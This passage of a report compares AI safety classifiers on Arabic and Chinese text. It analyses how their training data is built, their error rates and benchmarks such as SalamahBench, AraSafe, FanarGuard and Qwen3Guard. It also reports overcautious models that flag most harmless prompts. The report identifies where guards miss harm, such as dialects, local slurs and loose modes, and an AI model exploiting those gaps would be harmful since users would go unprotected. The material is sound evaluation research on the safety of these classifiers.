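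Adaptation did not help much with cultural content either. RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts that people translated and annotated, is meant to include culturally specific toxicity. Adaptation lowered the F1 there from 85.9 to 84.2 in Arabic and from 93.8 to 93.5 in Chinese. On the prompts that NVIDIA's own pipeline had labeled as cultural, adaptation raised the score by about two points in both languages, but plain translation already scored above 93.

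PolyGuard and NVIDIA's final classifier each score higher than the other on their own developers' tests. On the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts, PolyGuard scores 84.4 in Arabic and 84.9 in Chinese, compared with 77.7 and 79.4 for NVIDIA's classifier. On the responses in NVIDIA's test, NVIDIA's classifier scores 85.3 in Arabic and 85.2 in Chinese, compared with 81.1 and 80.7 for PolyGuard. PolyGuard's output also counted as a vote on the labels in NVIDIA's adapted data, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

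Two of the seven test sets, MultiJail and XSafety, do not allow a fair comparison with English. NVIDIA's figures imply that every Arabic and Chinese prompt in them counts as harmful, while some of the English ones count as harmless. For MultiJail, the recall figures are consistent with 281 harmful prompts in English and 315 each in Arabic and Chinese. The Arabic and Chinese scores on these two tests therefore do not account for false alarms.

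The final classifier still flags only about half of the XSafety prompts in each language, up from 14% in Arabic and 24% in Chinese for the English-only classifier. Some of the unflagged prompts may not be errors, because a few XSafety prompts, according to Kumar and colleagues, are innocuous in themselves and serve only to provoke harmful answers.

Arabic recall improved most on Aya Red-teaming, a human-annotated set of harmful prompts. The English-only classifier caught 28% of the Arabic prompts, and the final one caught 94%. NVIDIA's comparison on this test does not include Chinese.

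NVIDIA also varied the number of training languages and averaged the results over 17 languages. With English and Hindi alone, the F1 for prompts on its own test was 79.1. Adding Arabic and Japanese raised it to 84.3, and then adding Spanish and Chinese raised it by only 0.5. An eight-point gain in Chinese alone would have raised the 17-language average by about that much, so the small increase does not show that a developer can leave out Chinese.

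### Translating harmful and harmless prompts together

Astroware AI generates the training data for its HaloGuard classifier from a written safety policy with 2,940 subcategories. For each type of harmful prompt, a language model also writes harmless prompts on the same topic with much of the same vocabulary. A request for help with arson might be paired with a question about how investigators detect accelerants after a fire. The pairs are meant to stop the classifier from treating every mention of accelerants as a sign of harm.

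For an early version of its classifier, Astroware translated only the harmful prompts. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, that version was almost certain that the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" was unsafe. All the Chinese text in its training data was harmful, so it could classify every Chinese training example correctly from the script alone. Adding more harmful Chinese text without safe examples would have strengthened this association. The company gives no error rates for the early version, so it is unclear how often the problem occurred.

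In Astroware's preliminary tests, by contrast, English-only training left the classifier with a much higher false-negative rate on translated harmful prompts than on English ones. The company therefore began translating both halves of each pair into 46 languages. The Arabic translations are in Modern Standard Arabic. Each translated prompt is in a single language, so code-switching remains only partly covered.

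Too many harmless translations can also make a classifier miss more harm. When Astroware first merged the data from all the languages without limits, harmless translations reached 65.6% of the data, and the classifier caught less harm in English. The company then limited every language except English to eight samples per subcategory.

By Astroware's own figures, harmful prompts make up 25.4% of the data in Chinese, Japanese and Korean (CJK) and 27.7% in the Arabic-script languages (Arabic, Persian and Urdu), although the company claims that harmful and safe prompts are roughly equal in number in each language. Excluding the many general safe prompts that do not belong to any pair raises the harmful shares to only 32% and 35%. The company blames the imbalance on translators' refusals, which remove between 5% and 20% of harmful prompts in a typical language. But losing 20% of the harmful prompts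 from an even split would still leave a harmful share of 44%.

### Refusals, repetition and softened requests

Language models often refuse to translate harmful text, and an automated pipeline may save the refusal as the translation. Astroware discovered this when its filter, which searched only for English phrases, let a Swahili refusal into its data with a harmless label. A refusal labeled harmful would do more damage, since it would teach the classifier that a polite apology is unsafe.

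The filter described in *HaloGuard 1.0* now compares the embedding of each translation with those of 16 typical refusals in several languages and discards the translation if the similarity exceeds 0.72. In the company's tests, refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and real translations between 0.40 and 0.61.

Models can also get stuck repeating the same words. This affected more than 27% of one model's output in Yoruba, a West African language. A second filter discards translations of eight or more words if they have too few distinct words or repeat any pair of words four or more times.

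Softened translations are harder to detect because they can be fluent and contain no refusal. For example, a model might turn a request for instructions on poisoning someone into a general question about poisons. If that question keeps its harmful label, the classifier learns to flag harmless questions. Astroware uses a second language model to check that each translation of a harmful prompt keeps the intent and detail of the English. It does not check translations of harmless prompts, because softening leaves them harmless, so it would miss a mistranslation that makes a harmless prompt harmful.

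The checking model can be wrong as well. In a pilot with Amharic, an Ethiopian language related to Arabic, it rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations, although the refusal filter and a manual review showed that the translations were accurate. Astroware then switched the check off for Amharic and other African languages with little digital text. The check still applies to Arabic and Chinese, but the pilot does not show how often it is wrong in those languages. If it often rejected accurate translations, the data would contain fewer harmful examples, with no visible error in what remained.

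NVIDIA chose Mixtral-8x22B and Google Translate partly because neither refuses harmful text. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoided refusals by replacing the harmful words in each prompt with a placeholder, such as one for an illegal substance, and translating the harmless template that remained. A model then filled the placeholder directly in the target language, once with something harmful and once with something harmless.

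Neuwinger and colleagues used the data to train and test chatbots, but the method could also produce matched pairs of harmful and harmless text for a classifier. The harmless examples seem harder to get right. Native or fluent speakers agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. When they disagreed with a harmless label, it was often because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful. A classifier trained on such pairs could learn to label harmful text as safe.

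### HaloGuard's error rates

HaloGuard comes in two sizes, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. The table shows part of Astroware's own results, in percent.

| Language group | False-positive rate, 0.8B | False-positive rate, 4B | False-negative rate, 0.8B | False-negative rate, 4B | F1, 0.8B | F1, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 16.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 87.1 | 90.3 |
| CJK | 22.5 | 17.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 86.4 | 88.6 |
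| Arabic-script | 22.9 | 17.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 85.9 | 88.2 |
| European and Semitic | 16.2 | 12.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 89.8 | 91.6 |

Astroware presents these as results on its own multilingual test, but they probably come from PolyGuardPrompts. PolyGuardPrompts has one Arabic-script language (Arabic), three East Asian languages, ten European languages, Hindi, Thai and English. Weighting each group's result by its number of languages reproduces the published averages for both models almost exactly. If the results do come from PolyGuardPrompts, the Arabic-script row covers only Arabic. That would also explain why the F1 scores match on the company's two supposedly separate multilingual tests.

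On the test in the table, the smaller model wrongly flags 22.1% of harmless English prompts, only 0.4 points below its CJK rate and 0.8 below its Arabic-script rate. The results therefore offer little evidence that Arabic or Chinese script causes the false positives. *HaloGuard 1.0* concludes that the classifier still flags too much text in non-Latin scripts, but it compares the rates for those scripts with an English rate of 4.3% from seven other tests.

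Comparing different tests also makes the figures for missed harm look better than they are. Astroware says the smaller model misses less harm in every other language group than in English, where its false-negative rate is 9.5%, but that figure also comes from the seven other tests. In the table, the rates for CJK (1.4%) and Arabic script (2.0%) are low but several times the English rate of 0.3%.

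The smaller model's false-positive rate is far higher in the Indic group (68.5%) and the Southeast Asian group (62.7%), which the table omits. Astroware attributes the high rates to these groups having the smallest shares of harmful training examples, 28.7% and 30.1%. But the shares are even smaller for CJK (25.4%), Arabic script (27.7%) and the European group (26.7%), where the classifier does much better. A shortage of harmful examples would also normally make a classifier flag less text.

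The total amount of data does not explain the difference either. The average Indic language has about 1.3% of the training data, the average Arabic-script language 1.4% and the average European language 1.3%. PolyGuard scores above 83 in both Hindi and Thai on PolyGuardPrompts, so the test is not unusually hard in those languages, and the cause remains unknown.

All these figures come from Astroware, the company that built HaloGuard, and they are not always consistent. For example, Astroware gives the larger model's false-positive rate on English tests as 2.4%, 3.5% and 4.7% in different places. The results do not cover insults and slurs on their own, which HaloGuard treats as safe unless the user asks for something harmful.

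### What a test translated from English cannot measure

Harms missing from an English test are also missing from its translations. A classifier could get a perfect score on the translated test and still miss harms such as Chinese messages that replace a banned word with one that sounds like it, or slurs that exist only in Moroccan Arabic.

Suppose a classifier misses 2% of the harmful prompts in a translated test, but half of the harmful messages that use local expressions. If those messages make up 30% of the harmful messages in real Arabic traffic, and the classifier misses 2% of the rest, its true false-negative rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 50%, or 16.4%. The test doesn't show this difference because it contains no harmful messages that use local expressions.

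Translated text also differs in style from everyday messages. *HaloGuard 1.0* notes that language models tend to turn slang and short, careless requests into polished standard prose. Astroware tries to prevent this by having the model name the tone of the original before translating it. If both the training data and the test are too formal, the classifier may perform worse on real messages with no drop in its test score.

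An experiment by Kumar and colleagues suggests that a classifier can score much higher on a test that shares a source with its training data. They trained one version of their Qwen-based classifier only on translations and another only on real conversations, with less than a third as much data. On PolyGuardPrompts, which was translated from the same English collection as the first version's training data, the first version had an average F1 of 85.0 and the second 64.7. On a group of other multilingual tests, both scored about 74.6.

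The two versions were also trained on labels produced in different ways, which may explain some of the gap on PolyGuardPrompts. Most of the other multilingual tests are translations as well, and the averages do not show Arabic and Chinese separately. The experiment therefore does not show how well either version handles text originally written in Arabic or Chinese.

Using a different English source for the training data only partly solves the problem. Astroware considers PolyGuardPrompts an independent test of HaloGuard, saying that the two share no English source. But the texts Astroware lists as models for its synthetic prompts include 49,550 records from WildGuard, more than from any other source. The company excluded the test portions of such datasets, so HaloGuard probably did not see the test prompts themselves, though it may still have learned their style.

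Translated test prompts also keep their English labels, which can be wrong. If an English prompt is harmless but its Arabic translation would count as harmful in Saudi Arabia, the test still scores "safe" as the correct answer. Native speakers can correct such labels when they review translations, but adding the missing kinds of harm requires text originally written in Arabic or Chinese.

### Generating regional text instead

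*SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) generated training data for Southeast Asia instead of translating it from English. Its eight languages include Thai, Vietnamese and Burmese, but not Arabic or Chinese. For each prompt, the system chooses a country, one of 53 cultural topics and an intended safety label. One model writes guidelines for the prompt, and another writes the prompt in the target language from the point of view of a person of a given age, sex and country.

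A model then labels each text ten times, and the average determines whether it counts as safe, sensitive or harmful. The researchers discarded texts whose label or cultural setting did not match the plan, which eventually left 870,000 samples per language. Unlike NVIDIA's pipeline, this one does not require a text to keep the label of an English original. It can therefore include text that is harmful in one country and harmless in another, as long as the labelling model labels it correctly for each country.

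The method still depends on how well the models handle the language. Native speakers rated both the writing and the labels as poor in 8.24% of the samples they checked. Most of these were in Burmese, where the model sometimes mixed in Thai and English and the labels were wrong. Developers who tried the same approach in Moroccan Arabic or Cantonese might have similar problems, even if their models write Modern Standard Arabic and Mandarin well.

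On a test of regional culture that Tasawong helped create, the largest SEA-Guard model scored 79.5 for prompts and 75.2 for responses, while Google's ShieldGemma scored 75.1 and 55.2. These figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds, so they are not comparable with F1. The two classifiers have different base models and training data, so the gap between their scores does not show the benefit of generating regional text. To measure that, Tasawong and colleagues would have to train the same model on translations and test both versions on native text.

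## How guard models perform in Arabic

Guard models vary widely in how much unsafe Arabic text they catch. *SalamahBench*, a test designed mainly to measure how safely Arabic language models respond to harmful requests, also compared three guard models with human labels on 1,440 Arabic responses. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard caught 89% of the unsafe responses, Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 23% and PolyGuard caught 7%. Almost all the responses were in Modern Standard Arabic, so the comparison gives little idea of how well these models handle dialects.

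### The prompts in SalamahBench

The benchmark has 8,270 harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic. Each also exists in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic, which makes 49,620 texts. The developers took nearly all the prompts from nine existing datasets and added 100 about defamation. They built the benchmark in four steps:

1. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a language model from Google, put the prompts that were in English or in dialect into Modern Standard Arabic.
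2. Two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, judged whether each prompt was harmful.
3. People settled the cases where the two models disagreed, then checked that each prompt was harmful and belonged in its category.
4. Gemini translated the approved prompts into the five regional varieties.

Some of the source text was already in dialect. The Arabic part of RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic text, has 1,050 prompts. According to *SalamahBench*, native speakers of Egyptian, Levantine and Saudi Arabic translated 1,000 from English, and the other 50 are new prompts about local culture. Most prompts in the set are unfinished sentences for a model to continue, with many insults and swear words, rather than requests for help with a crime. NVIDIA's classifier did far better on this set after training on translations, so translated data seems to help with text from native speakers too. But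 1,000 of the prompts have no dialect label, so the scores cannot show which dialects the classifier handles well.

The benchmark also draws on prompts, some in dialect, that *AraSafe* (Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly, 2025) collected from Arabic speakers. The benchmark's developers converted every prompt to standard Arabic and translated it back, which gave them matching versions but removed the original dialect.

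Two native Arabic-speaking safety experts reviewed the standard text. Both labelled a random 500 of the 10,754 candidate prompts, and they agreed on whether a prompt was harmful 94.4% of the time. Only one expert checked each of the remaining 10,254 prompts. The experts saw the developers' proposed category and could accept or reject it, but not choose another. Rejected prompts went into a group called "Others", together with harmful prompts that fitted no category. This group makes up 42% of the benchmark.

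Native speakers have rated only 120 of the 8,270 Egyptian dialect versions, and the developers are still extending the check to the other four varieties. Those 120 scored 4.99 out of 5 for preserving the meaning and 4.98 for preserving the harmful intent. Their lowest score, 4.59, was for sounding like real Egyptian Arabic rather than the standard language with a few words changed.

For the other varieties, the only evidence of quality is a trial in which another Gemini model gave 500 translations across all five dialects an average score of 99 out of 100. A model from the same family may share the translator's mistakes. This risk is probably greatest for Moroccan Arabic, which differs greatly from standard Arabic.

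### How dialect affects the language models

The developers sent the prompts to three language models built for Arabic: ALLaM 2, Fanar 2 and Karnak 1. The *attack success rate* is the share of a language model's responses that a guard model flags as unsafe. For their main results, the developers used Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which also counts controversial responses as unsafe.

*Dialect Shift* measures how this rate changes between Modern Standard Arabic and a dialect. It uses the average rate across eleven categories of harm, each with equal weight, and leaves out "Others":

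Dialect Shift = average rate in the dialect − average rate in Modern Standard Arabic

ALLaM 2 has an average rate of 7.4% in Modern Standard Arabic and 8.3% in Moroccan Arabic, a Dialect Shift of +0.9 percentage points.

*Category-Specific Dialect Deviation* shows whether one category changes more than the average:

Category-Specific Dialect Deviation = change in the category − Dialect Shift

ALLaM 2's rate of unsafe responses to intellectual property prompts, such as requests for the full text of a copyrighted book, rises from 22.9% in standard Arabic to 40.4% in Moroccan Arabic. This 17.5-point increase is 16.6 points above the model's average change of 0.9 points. Of the 166 prompts in this category, 42 drew an unsafe response only in Moroccan Arabic and 13 only in standard Arabic. Without this category, ALLaM 2's average rate would be slightly lower in Moroccan Arabic than in standard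 Arabic.

A category can have a low deviation and still be unsafe. Karnak 1 gives unsafe responses to 62.7% of the intellectual property prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and to 60–64% in the dialects. The deviation for intellectual property is negative in every dialect because the model's other categories get worse on average.

Dialect affects the three models differently. Karnak 1's average rate rises in all five dialects, by 2.6 to 5.1 points. Fanar 2's rises by 1.5 points on average, while ALLaM 2 shows no clear overall change. Qwen 3.8, a general multilingual model from Alibaba, gives unsafe responses to 1.4% of all prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and 2.5% to 3.6% in the dialects. Translation errors could explain part of these differences, especially in the four dialects that native speakers have not checked.

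These figures describe the language models, and they are only as accurate as the guard model that produced them. The table gives each language model's attack success rate (in percent) across all six varieties, according to three guard models.

| Guard model | ALLaM 2 | Fanar 2 | Karnak 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 4.4 | 9.2 | 19.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 8.8 |
| PolyGuard | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

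Karnak 1 is the least safe of the three models according to Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4, and the safest according to PolyGuard. All three guard models judged the same responses, so at least one of them must be badly wrong.

### Guard models compared with human labels

To find out which guard model to trust, the developers asked two experts to label every response in a set of 1,440, with 480 from each of three language models. The experts agreed on whether a response was safe in 86% of cases, and a third person decided the rest. In the final labels, 610 responses were unsafe. The table gives the published accuracy and the error rates calculated from the published counts, in percent.

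| Guard model | Accuracy | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 84.7 | 11.0 | 18.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3 | 76.6 | 3.9 |
| PolyGuard | 59.0 | 93.3 | 2.5 |
| Majority vote of the three | 67.8 | 71.5 | 3.4 |

Qwen3Guard flags too many safe responses, while Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard miss too many unsafe ones. PolyGuard's accuracy is 59.0%, only 1.4 points above the 57.6% that a classifier would reach by labeling every response safe. Combining the three by vote does not help, because Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard usually outvote Qwen3Guard when it correctly flags an unsafe response.

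Qwen3Guard's false alarms are concentrated in a few categories. It flagged 31 of 87 safe responses to prompts about child sexual exploitation and 27 of 87 about sex-related crimes, but only one of 77 about defamation. Llama Guard 4 did best on intellectual property, where it flagged 42% of the unsafe responses, and worst on hate, where it flagged about 5% (two of 42).

Qwen3Guard is probably worse at catching harm than its results suggest, because of how the developers chose the responses. They aimed for a sample in which about half the responses had been flagged by at least one guard model and half by none. Qwen3Guard flagged only 11% of the full set of 148,860 responses from the three models, so the sample underrepresents the responses it passed, including the harmful ones it missed.

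By a rough calculation, Qwen3Guard's recall would be about 52% on the full set, compared with 89% in the sample. In the sample, 67 of the 744 responses it passed were unsafe, or 9%. If the same share applied to the 132,000 responses it passed in the full set, it would have missed about 12,000 unsafe responses and caught about 13,000. The true recall may be higher, because the sample also contains extra responses that only the other guard models flagged. The false-positive rate would also fall, to about 3%.

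The test also provides little evidence about how guard models handle dialect. Five in six prompts were in a dialect, but the language models answered almost entirely in Modern Standard Arabic, with only 22 of 1,440 responses in a regional variety, 15 of them in Moroccan. The developers did not measure how accurately the guard models classify the prompts themselves, which is where dialect would matter most. The benchmark also cannot provide a false-positive rate for prompt screening, because it has no harmless prompts.

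In a smaller check, *SalamahBench* tested the Arabic and English filter from *FanarGuard* on 120 of the responses. The filter classified 101 correctly, or 84%, but caught only seven of the 24 unsafe ones. Labeling every response safe would have given an accuracy of 80%.

The developers also used the three Arabic language models as judges. Karnak 1 matched the human label in 59.3% of cases, ALLaM 2 in 51.3% and Fanar 2 in 47.0%. These models chose among four labels (refusal, safe, controversial and unsafe), so their scores are not comparable with the guard models' accuracy on two labels. The results also depended heavily on which model had written the responses. Fanar 2 matched the human label for 65.6% of Karnak 1's responses but only 38.3% of its own.

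### Prompts written by Arabic speakers

AraSafe includes both harmless and harmful prompts, and people wrote the whole test set. Mubarak and colleagues recruited 110 participants, including 74 from Egypt and 23 from Syria, who wrote more than 120,000 prompts over three months. The test set is a random sample of 12,141 of these prompts. Two Egyptian experts labelled each prompt as safe or as one of eight types of harm. They agreed on whether a prompt was safe or harmful in 97% of cases, and the researchers resolved the rest.

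AraSafe also includes 12,264 prompts written by GPT-4o, all of them harmful. The human-written part contains only 1,258 harmful prompts, about 9% of the dataset's harmful total. Only 22 human-written prompts are about misinformation and 29 ask for explicit content, compared with more than 1,500 synthetic prompts in each category.

The participants who wrote the human-written prompts knew that they were taking part in research and were asked to write on set topics. One of these was safety, with examples such as fraud, blackmail and terrorism. Mubarak and colleagues describe the prompts as naturally occurring, but the harmful ones show how Arabic speakers phrase such requests when asked to, which may be more direct than what someone who meant harm would write.

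Most of the text is in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). An automatic dialect identifier labeled 84% of the prompts as MSA, 5% as Gulf, 5% as Levantine, 4% as North African and 3% as Nile Valley Arabic. In a manual check of 500 prompts, about 90% were in MSA. The identifier's breakdown by dialect looks unreliable. It found almost twice as many Gulf prompts as Nile Valley ones, but most of the participants came from Egypt and Sudan, and only one came from Saudi Arabia.

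Mubarak and colleagues tested general language models and small classifiers they had trained on the human-written prompts, but they did not test any existing guard model. The table shows some of the results, in percent. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts. The error rates are calculated from the published accuracy and average recall.

| System | Macro F1 | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
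|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0 | 19 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 | 23 | 6 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 78.9 | 20 | 8 |
| AceGPT-v2-8B | 71.7 | 25 | 13 |
| Small classifier based on bge-m3 | 67.6 | 12 | 21 |
| ALLaM-7B | 47.1 | 15 | 50 |
| Jais-13B | 35.3 | 6 | 71 |

GPT-4o has the best overall score, yet it misses about one in five harmful prompts. It most often misses requests that violate someone's privacy. Jais misses the fewest harmful prompts but flags 71% of the harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, two general models not in the table, do no better than guessing.

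A language model can give safe answers and still be a poor classifier. ALLaM 2 gave the fewest unsafe answers of the three Arabic models in SalamahBench, while an earlier ALLaM flagged half of the harmless prompts in AraSafe as harmful. Caution may explain both results, since a cautious model may avoid unsafe answers by refusing readily but raise false alarms by treating every sensitive topic as harmful.

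The small classifiers' harmful training examples were all synthetic Arabic from GPT-4o, and the best classifier still caught 88% of the harmful prompts that people wrote. But about two-thirds of its flags were wrong, because harmless prompts far outnumber harmful ones in the test. The harmless training examples may also have contributed. They came from an Arabic question-answering dataset, so the classifier may have learned to tell factual questions from other text, and many harmless requests to a chatbot are not factual questions. Astroware's matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, described in the previous section, address this kind of mistake.

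Some of the apparent errors are mistakes in the human labels. Mubarak and colleagues examined 200 of the 1,267 cases in which Qwen3-8B disagreed with the annotators about the type of harm, and concluded that the annotators were wrong in about 10% of these. For example, the annotators had labeled the question "Is it permissible to sell an organ if I need money?" as "safe". In other cases, the model had mistaken a harmless request, such as a question about synonyms of the word "killer", for a harmful one.

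### Safety and cultural alignment in FanarGuard

The filter described in *FanarGuard* gives each prompt and response two scores from 1 to 5, one for harmlessness and one for *cultural alignment*, which measures how well the response fits norms widely held in Arab societies. If a user asks whether it is all right to eat frog meat, a reply that calls it a safe delicacy may score well for harmlessness and badly for cultural alignment.

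The developers trained the filter on data that language models had scored. The safety data contains 468,000 prompt-response pairs, split between training and testing. The developers took English examples from public datasets, translated them into Arabic with Google Translate and had a panel of language models score them. For cultural alignment, language models also wrote 22,264 new prompts on subjects such as divorce, inheritance, blasphemy and homosexuality. The panel scored each example in only one language, and the version in the other language received the same score.

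The 2-billion-parameter version has an average F1 of 82 on five public tests translated into Arabic, compared with 84 in English. The table compares it with other guard models.

| Guard model | English F1 | Arabic F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, based on Ministral | 79 | 83 |
| FanarGuard, 2B | 84 | 82 |
| PolyGuard, based on Qwen2.5 | 78 | 81 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 76 |
| WildGuard | 86 | 57 |
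| MD-Judge | 85 | 29 |

The scores of the two best English models, WildGuard and MD-Judge, drop the most in Arabic. The guard models trained on Arabic translations score about the same in Arabic as in English. Two of the five tests, BeaverTails and WildGuard, come from collections that also supplied training data for FanarGuard, which may raise its score.

The Qwen-based PolyGuard scores 81 on these translated tests but caught only 7% of the unsafe responses in SalamahBench. The responses in the translated tests were originally in English, while those in SalamahBench came from Arabic models, whose unsafe answers may be less explicit. Neither source explains the gap, but it is a strong reason not to judge an Arabic guard model by translated tests alone.

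The FanarGuard paper tests cultural alignment with 1,008 culturally sensitive prompts. Most came from Fanar chatbot logs in which users had reported a response as culturally inappropriate. Five language models and human writers supplied 1,448 responses, and three annotators, two in Egypt and one in Sudan, scored each response from 1 to 5. A quarter of the responses averaged below 3, which the paper treats as misaligned.

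The largest version of the filter differed from the annotators' average score by a mean of 0.79 points. The annotators differed from each other by 0.80, and *FanarGuard* concludes that the filter agrees with people more closely than people agree with each other. But the comparison favours the filter, because it is compared with the average of all three annotators, while each annotator is compared with the average of only the other two.

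If three annotators score a response 1, 3 and 5, their average is 3, so a filter that predicts 3 has an error of zero. Each annotator is compared with the average of the other two, so the annotators who chose 1 and 5 each have an error of 3, and the one who chose 3 has none. The filter's error is therefore lower than the annotators' average error of 2, even though the filter only picked the middle of the scale.

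Another measure, the intraclass correlation, also takes into account how well the scores separate good responses from bad ones. The filter scores 0.54 on this measure, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.64 for the annotators and an average of 0.38 for the language models that scored its training data. None of these figures is an error rate, so they do not show how many misaligned responses the filter would block.

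### Whose norms decide the label

FanarGuard's cultural score is based on a particular idea of Arab norms. Under its instructions, the panel of language models gives a 1 to a response that promotes views in conflict with core religious or cultural values, and a 5 to one that upholds them. A response in favour of equal inheritance for women could therefore get a low score, though many Arab women would agree with it. The developers say they wanted to capture sharp contrasts with Western norms and did not try to model differences between Arab communities.

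The instructions for the harmlessness score also mention Arab culture and Islamic values, so ignoring the cultural score is not enough for a company that wants to screen only for general safety.

The correct safety label for a response about politics can reverse depending on the point of view. *Testing LLMs safety in Arabic from two perspectives* (2025), from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, describes a dataset in which some responses have two labels, one from a government's perspective and one from the opposition's. To build it, native speakers helped translate a Chinese safety dataset into English and then Arabic, replacing Chinese names and events with Arab ones. The researchers added about 3,000 questions on regional matters, bringing the total to nearly 5,800.

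The researchers asked five language models the questions, and GPT-4o labelled the responses using written criteria for each perspective. For a question about government corruption in Lebanon, a response counts as harmful to the opposition if it denies the corruption, and as harmful to the government if its language could incite unrest. The same response may therefore be safe from one perspective and harmful from the other.

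If a guard model flags the call to protest but not the other reply, both decisions are right by the government's standard and wrong by the opposition's. An accuracy figure for such questions therefore means little unless readers know whose standard was used. GPT-4o produced the labels, so they are only a model's estimate of what each side would object to.

The three tests in this section that cover less obvious harms all use the same dataset, but in different ways. MBZUAI treats the political questions as matters of perspective. *FanarGuard* uses 84 of the regional questions as candidates for its cultural test. *SalamahBench* takes harmful prompts from the dataset but classifies the dataset's questions about political topics, human rights and regional issues as not harmful in themselves. A guard model could therefore receive three different verdicts for the same answer to the same question.

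### Dialects and harms still without a test

None of these tests gives a guard model's error rate on prompts that people wrote in a particular dialect. SalamahBench covers five varieties, but its dialect prompts come from a model, and it tested the guard models only on responses. AraSafe contains some dialect that people wrote, but does not report results for it separately from Standard Arabic. There are no separate results for Iraqi, Sudanese, Yemeni, Libyan, Tunisian or Algerian Arabic, for Arabic in Latin letters, or for messages that mix Arabic with French or English.

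Several kinds of harm also lack a usable test. SalamahBench leaves out unqualified medical, legal and financial advice, on the grounds that automated guard models cannot judge whether a disclaimer makes such advice acceptable. It puts misinformation in "Others", along with terrorism prompts from some of its sources. AraSafe has separate categories for misinformation and for terrorism or extremism, but they contain only 22 and 83 human-written prompts, respectively. If a classifier missed two of the 22 misinformation prompts, its measured false-negative rate would be 9%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 28%.

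## How guard models perform in Chinese

Guard models trained mainly on English often lose less accuracy in Chinese than in Arabic. On one set of toxic prompts, WildGuard's F1 falls from 93.9 in English to 80.6 in Chinese and 17.3 in Arabic. Chinese text is plentiful, and Chinese companies and universities build their own guard models, so a developer that leaves Chinese out probably has reasons other than a lack of material. The gaps are larger on tests of Chinese politics, Chinese law or questions first asked in Chinese.

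### The same tests in English, Chinese and Arabic

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares Alibaba's classifier with other guard models on two multilingual tests. The prompts come from RTP-LX, the set of toxic text described in the previous section, and the responses from PolyGuard's machine-translated test. The table gives F1 scores.

| Guard model | Prompts, English | Prompts, Chinese | Prompts, Arabic | Responses, English | Responses, Chinese | Responses, Arabic |
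|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 74.5 | 70.8 | 44.4 |
| Nemotron-Safety-Guard-V2 | 95.4 | 77.4 | 21.1 | 76.9 | 69.0 | 63.6 |
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 76.1 | 73.4 | 59.8 | 53.9 | 49.9 | 50.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 69.7 | 62.8 | 62.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 37.6 | 35.1 | 44.4 | 66.4 | 56.0 | 46.8 |
| PolyGuard | 91.2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 77.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 78.4 | 76.6 | 77.2 |
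| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 62.4 | 43.5 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 77.5 |

WildGuard and NVIDIA's Nemotron classifier were trained on English safety data, yet they keep most of their accuracy on Chinese prompts and lose most of it on Arabic ones. Their base models were probably pretrained on much more Chinese than Arabic. But Llama Guard 4 does slightly better on Arabic prompts than on Chinese ones, although it does poorly in all three languages, and PolyGuard does better on Arabic responses than on Chinese ones.

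In strict mode, Qwen3Guard does almost equally well in all three languages. In loose mode, its F1 for prompts is 12 points lower in Chinese and 31 points lower in Arabic than in English. The modes differ only in whether they count "controversial" prompts as unsafe, so Qwen3Guard must label many toxic Arabic prompts controversial where it would label similar English ones unsafe. A company that uses loose mode for an English chatbot would miss far more abuse if it added Arabic without changing the setting.

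The "controversial" label records disagreement between models, not between countries. The Qwen team split its training data in half and trained strict and lenient models on each half by changing the balance of safe and unsafe examples. These models then labelled the other half, and the team marked an item as controversial if the strict and lenient models disagreed. The label therefore identifies text near the models' boundary between safe and unsafe, and may not identify text that is acceptable in London but illegal in Beijing.

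### Political prompts and Qwen3Guard's lead

To compare guard models in Chinese, the Qwen team translated several English tests with Alibaba's own translation model. It also used PolST, an in-house set of politically sensitive text with 1,412 prompts and 4,038 responses. The next table gives the average F1 on two prompt tests, ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, in English and in Chinese translation. It also gives the F1 on PolST's prompts.

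| Guard model | English originals | Chinese translations | Political prompts in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 79.9 | 73.8 | 17.8 |
| Nemotron-Safety-Guard-V2 | 78.6 | 55.9 | 5.7 |
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 63.6 | 58.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65.1 | 58.5 | 19.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.2 | 56.7 | 18.9 |
| PolyGuard | 79.8 | 78.5 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 78.9 | 78.0 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 84.2 | 81.8 | 72.3 |

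The Qwen team reports average scores on Chinese prompts of 85.1 for the largest Qwen3Guard model and 68.4 for PolyGuard. Most of this gap comes from the PolST test. On the two translated tests, PolyGuard scores slightly higher than Qwen3Guard's strict mode and about three points lower than its loose mode. PolyGuard may have a small advantage on these two tests because its training data includes translations from the same collection as WildGuardTest.

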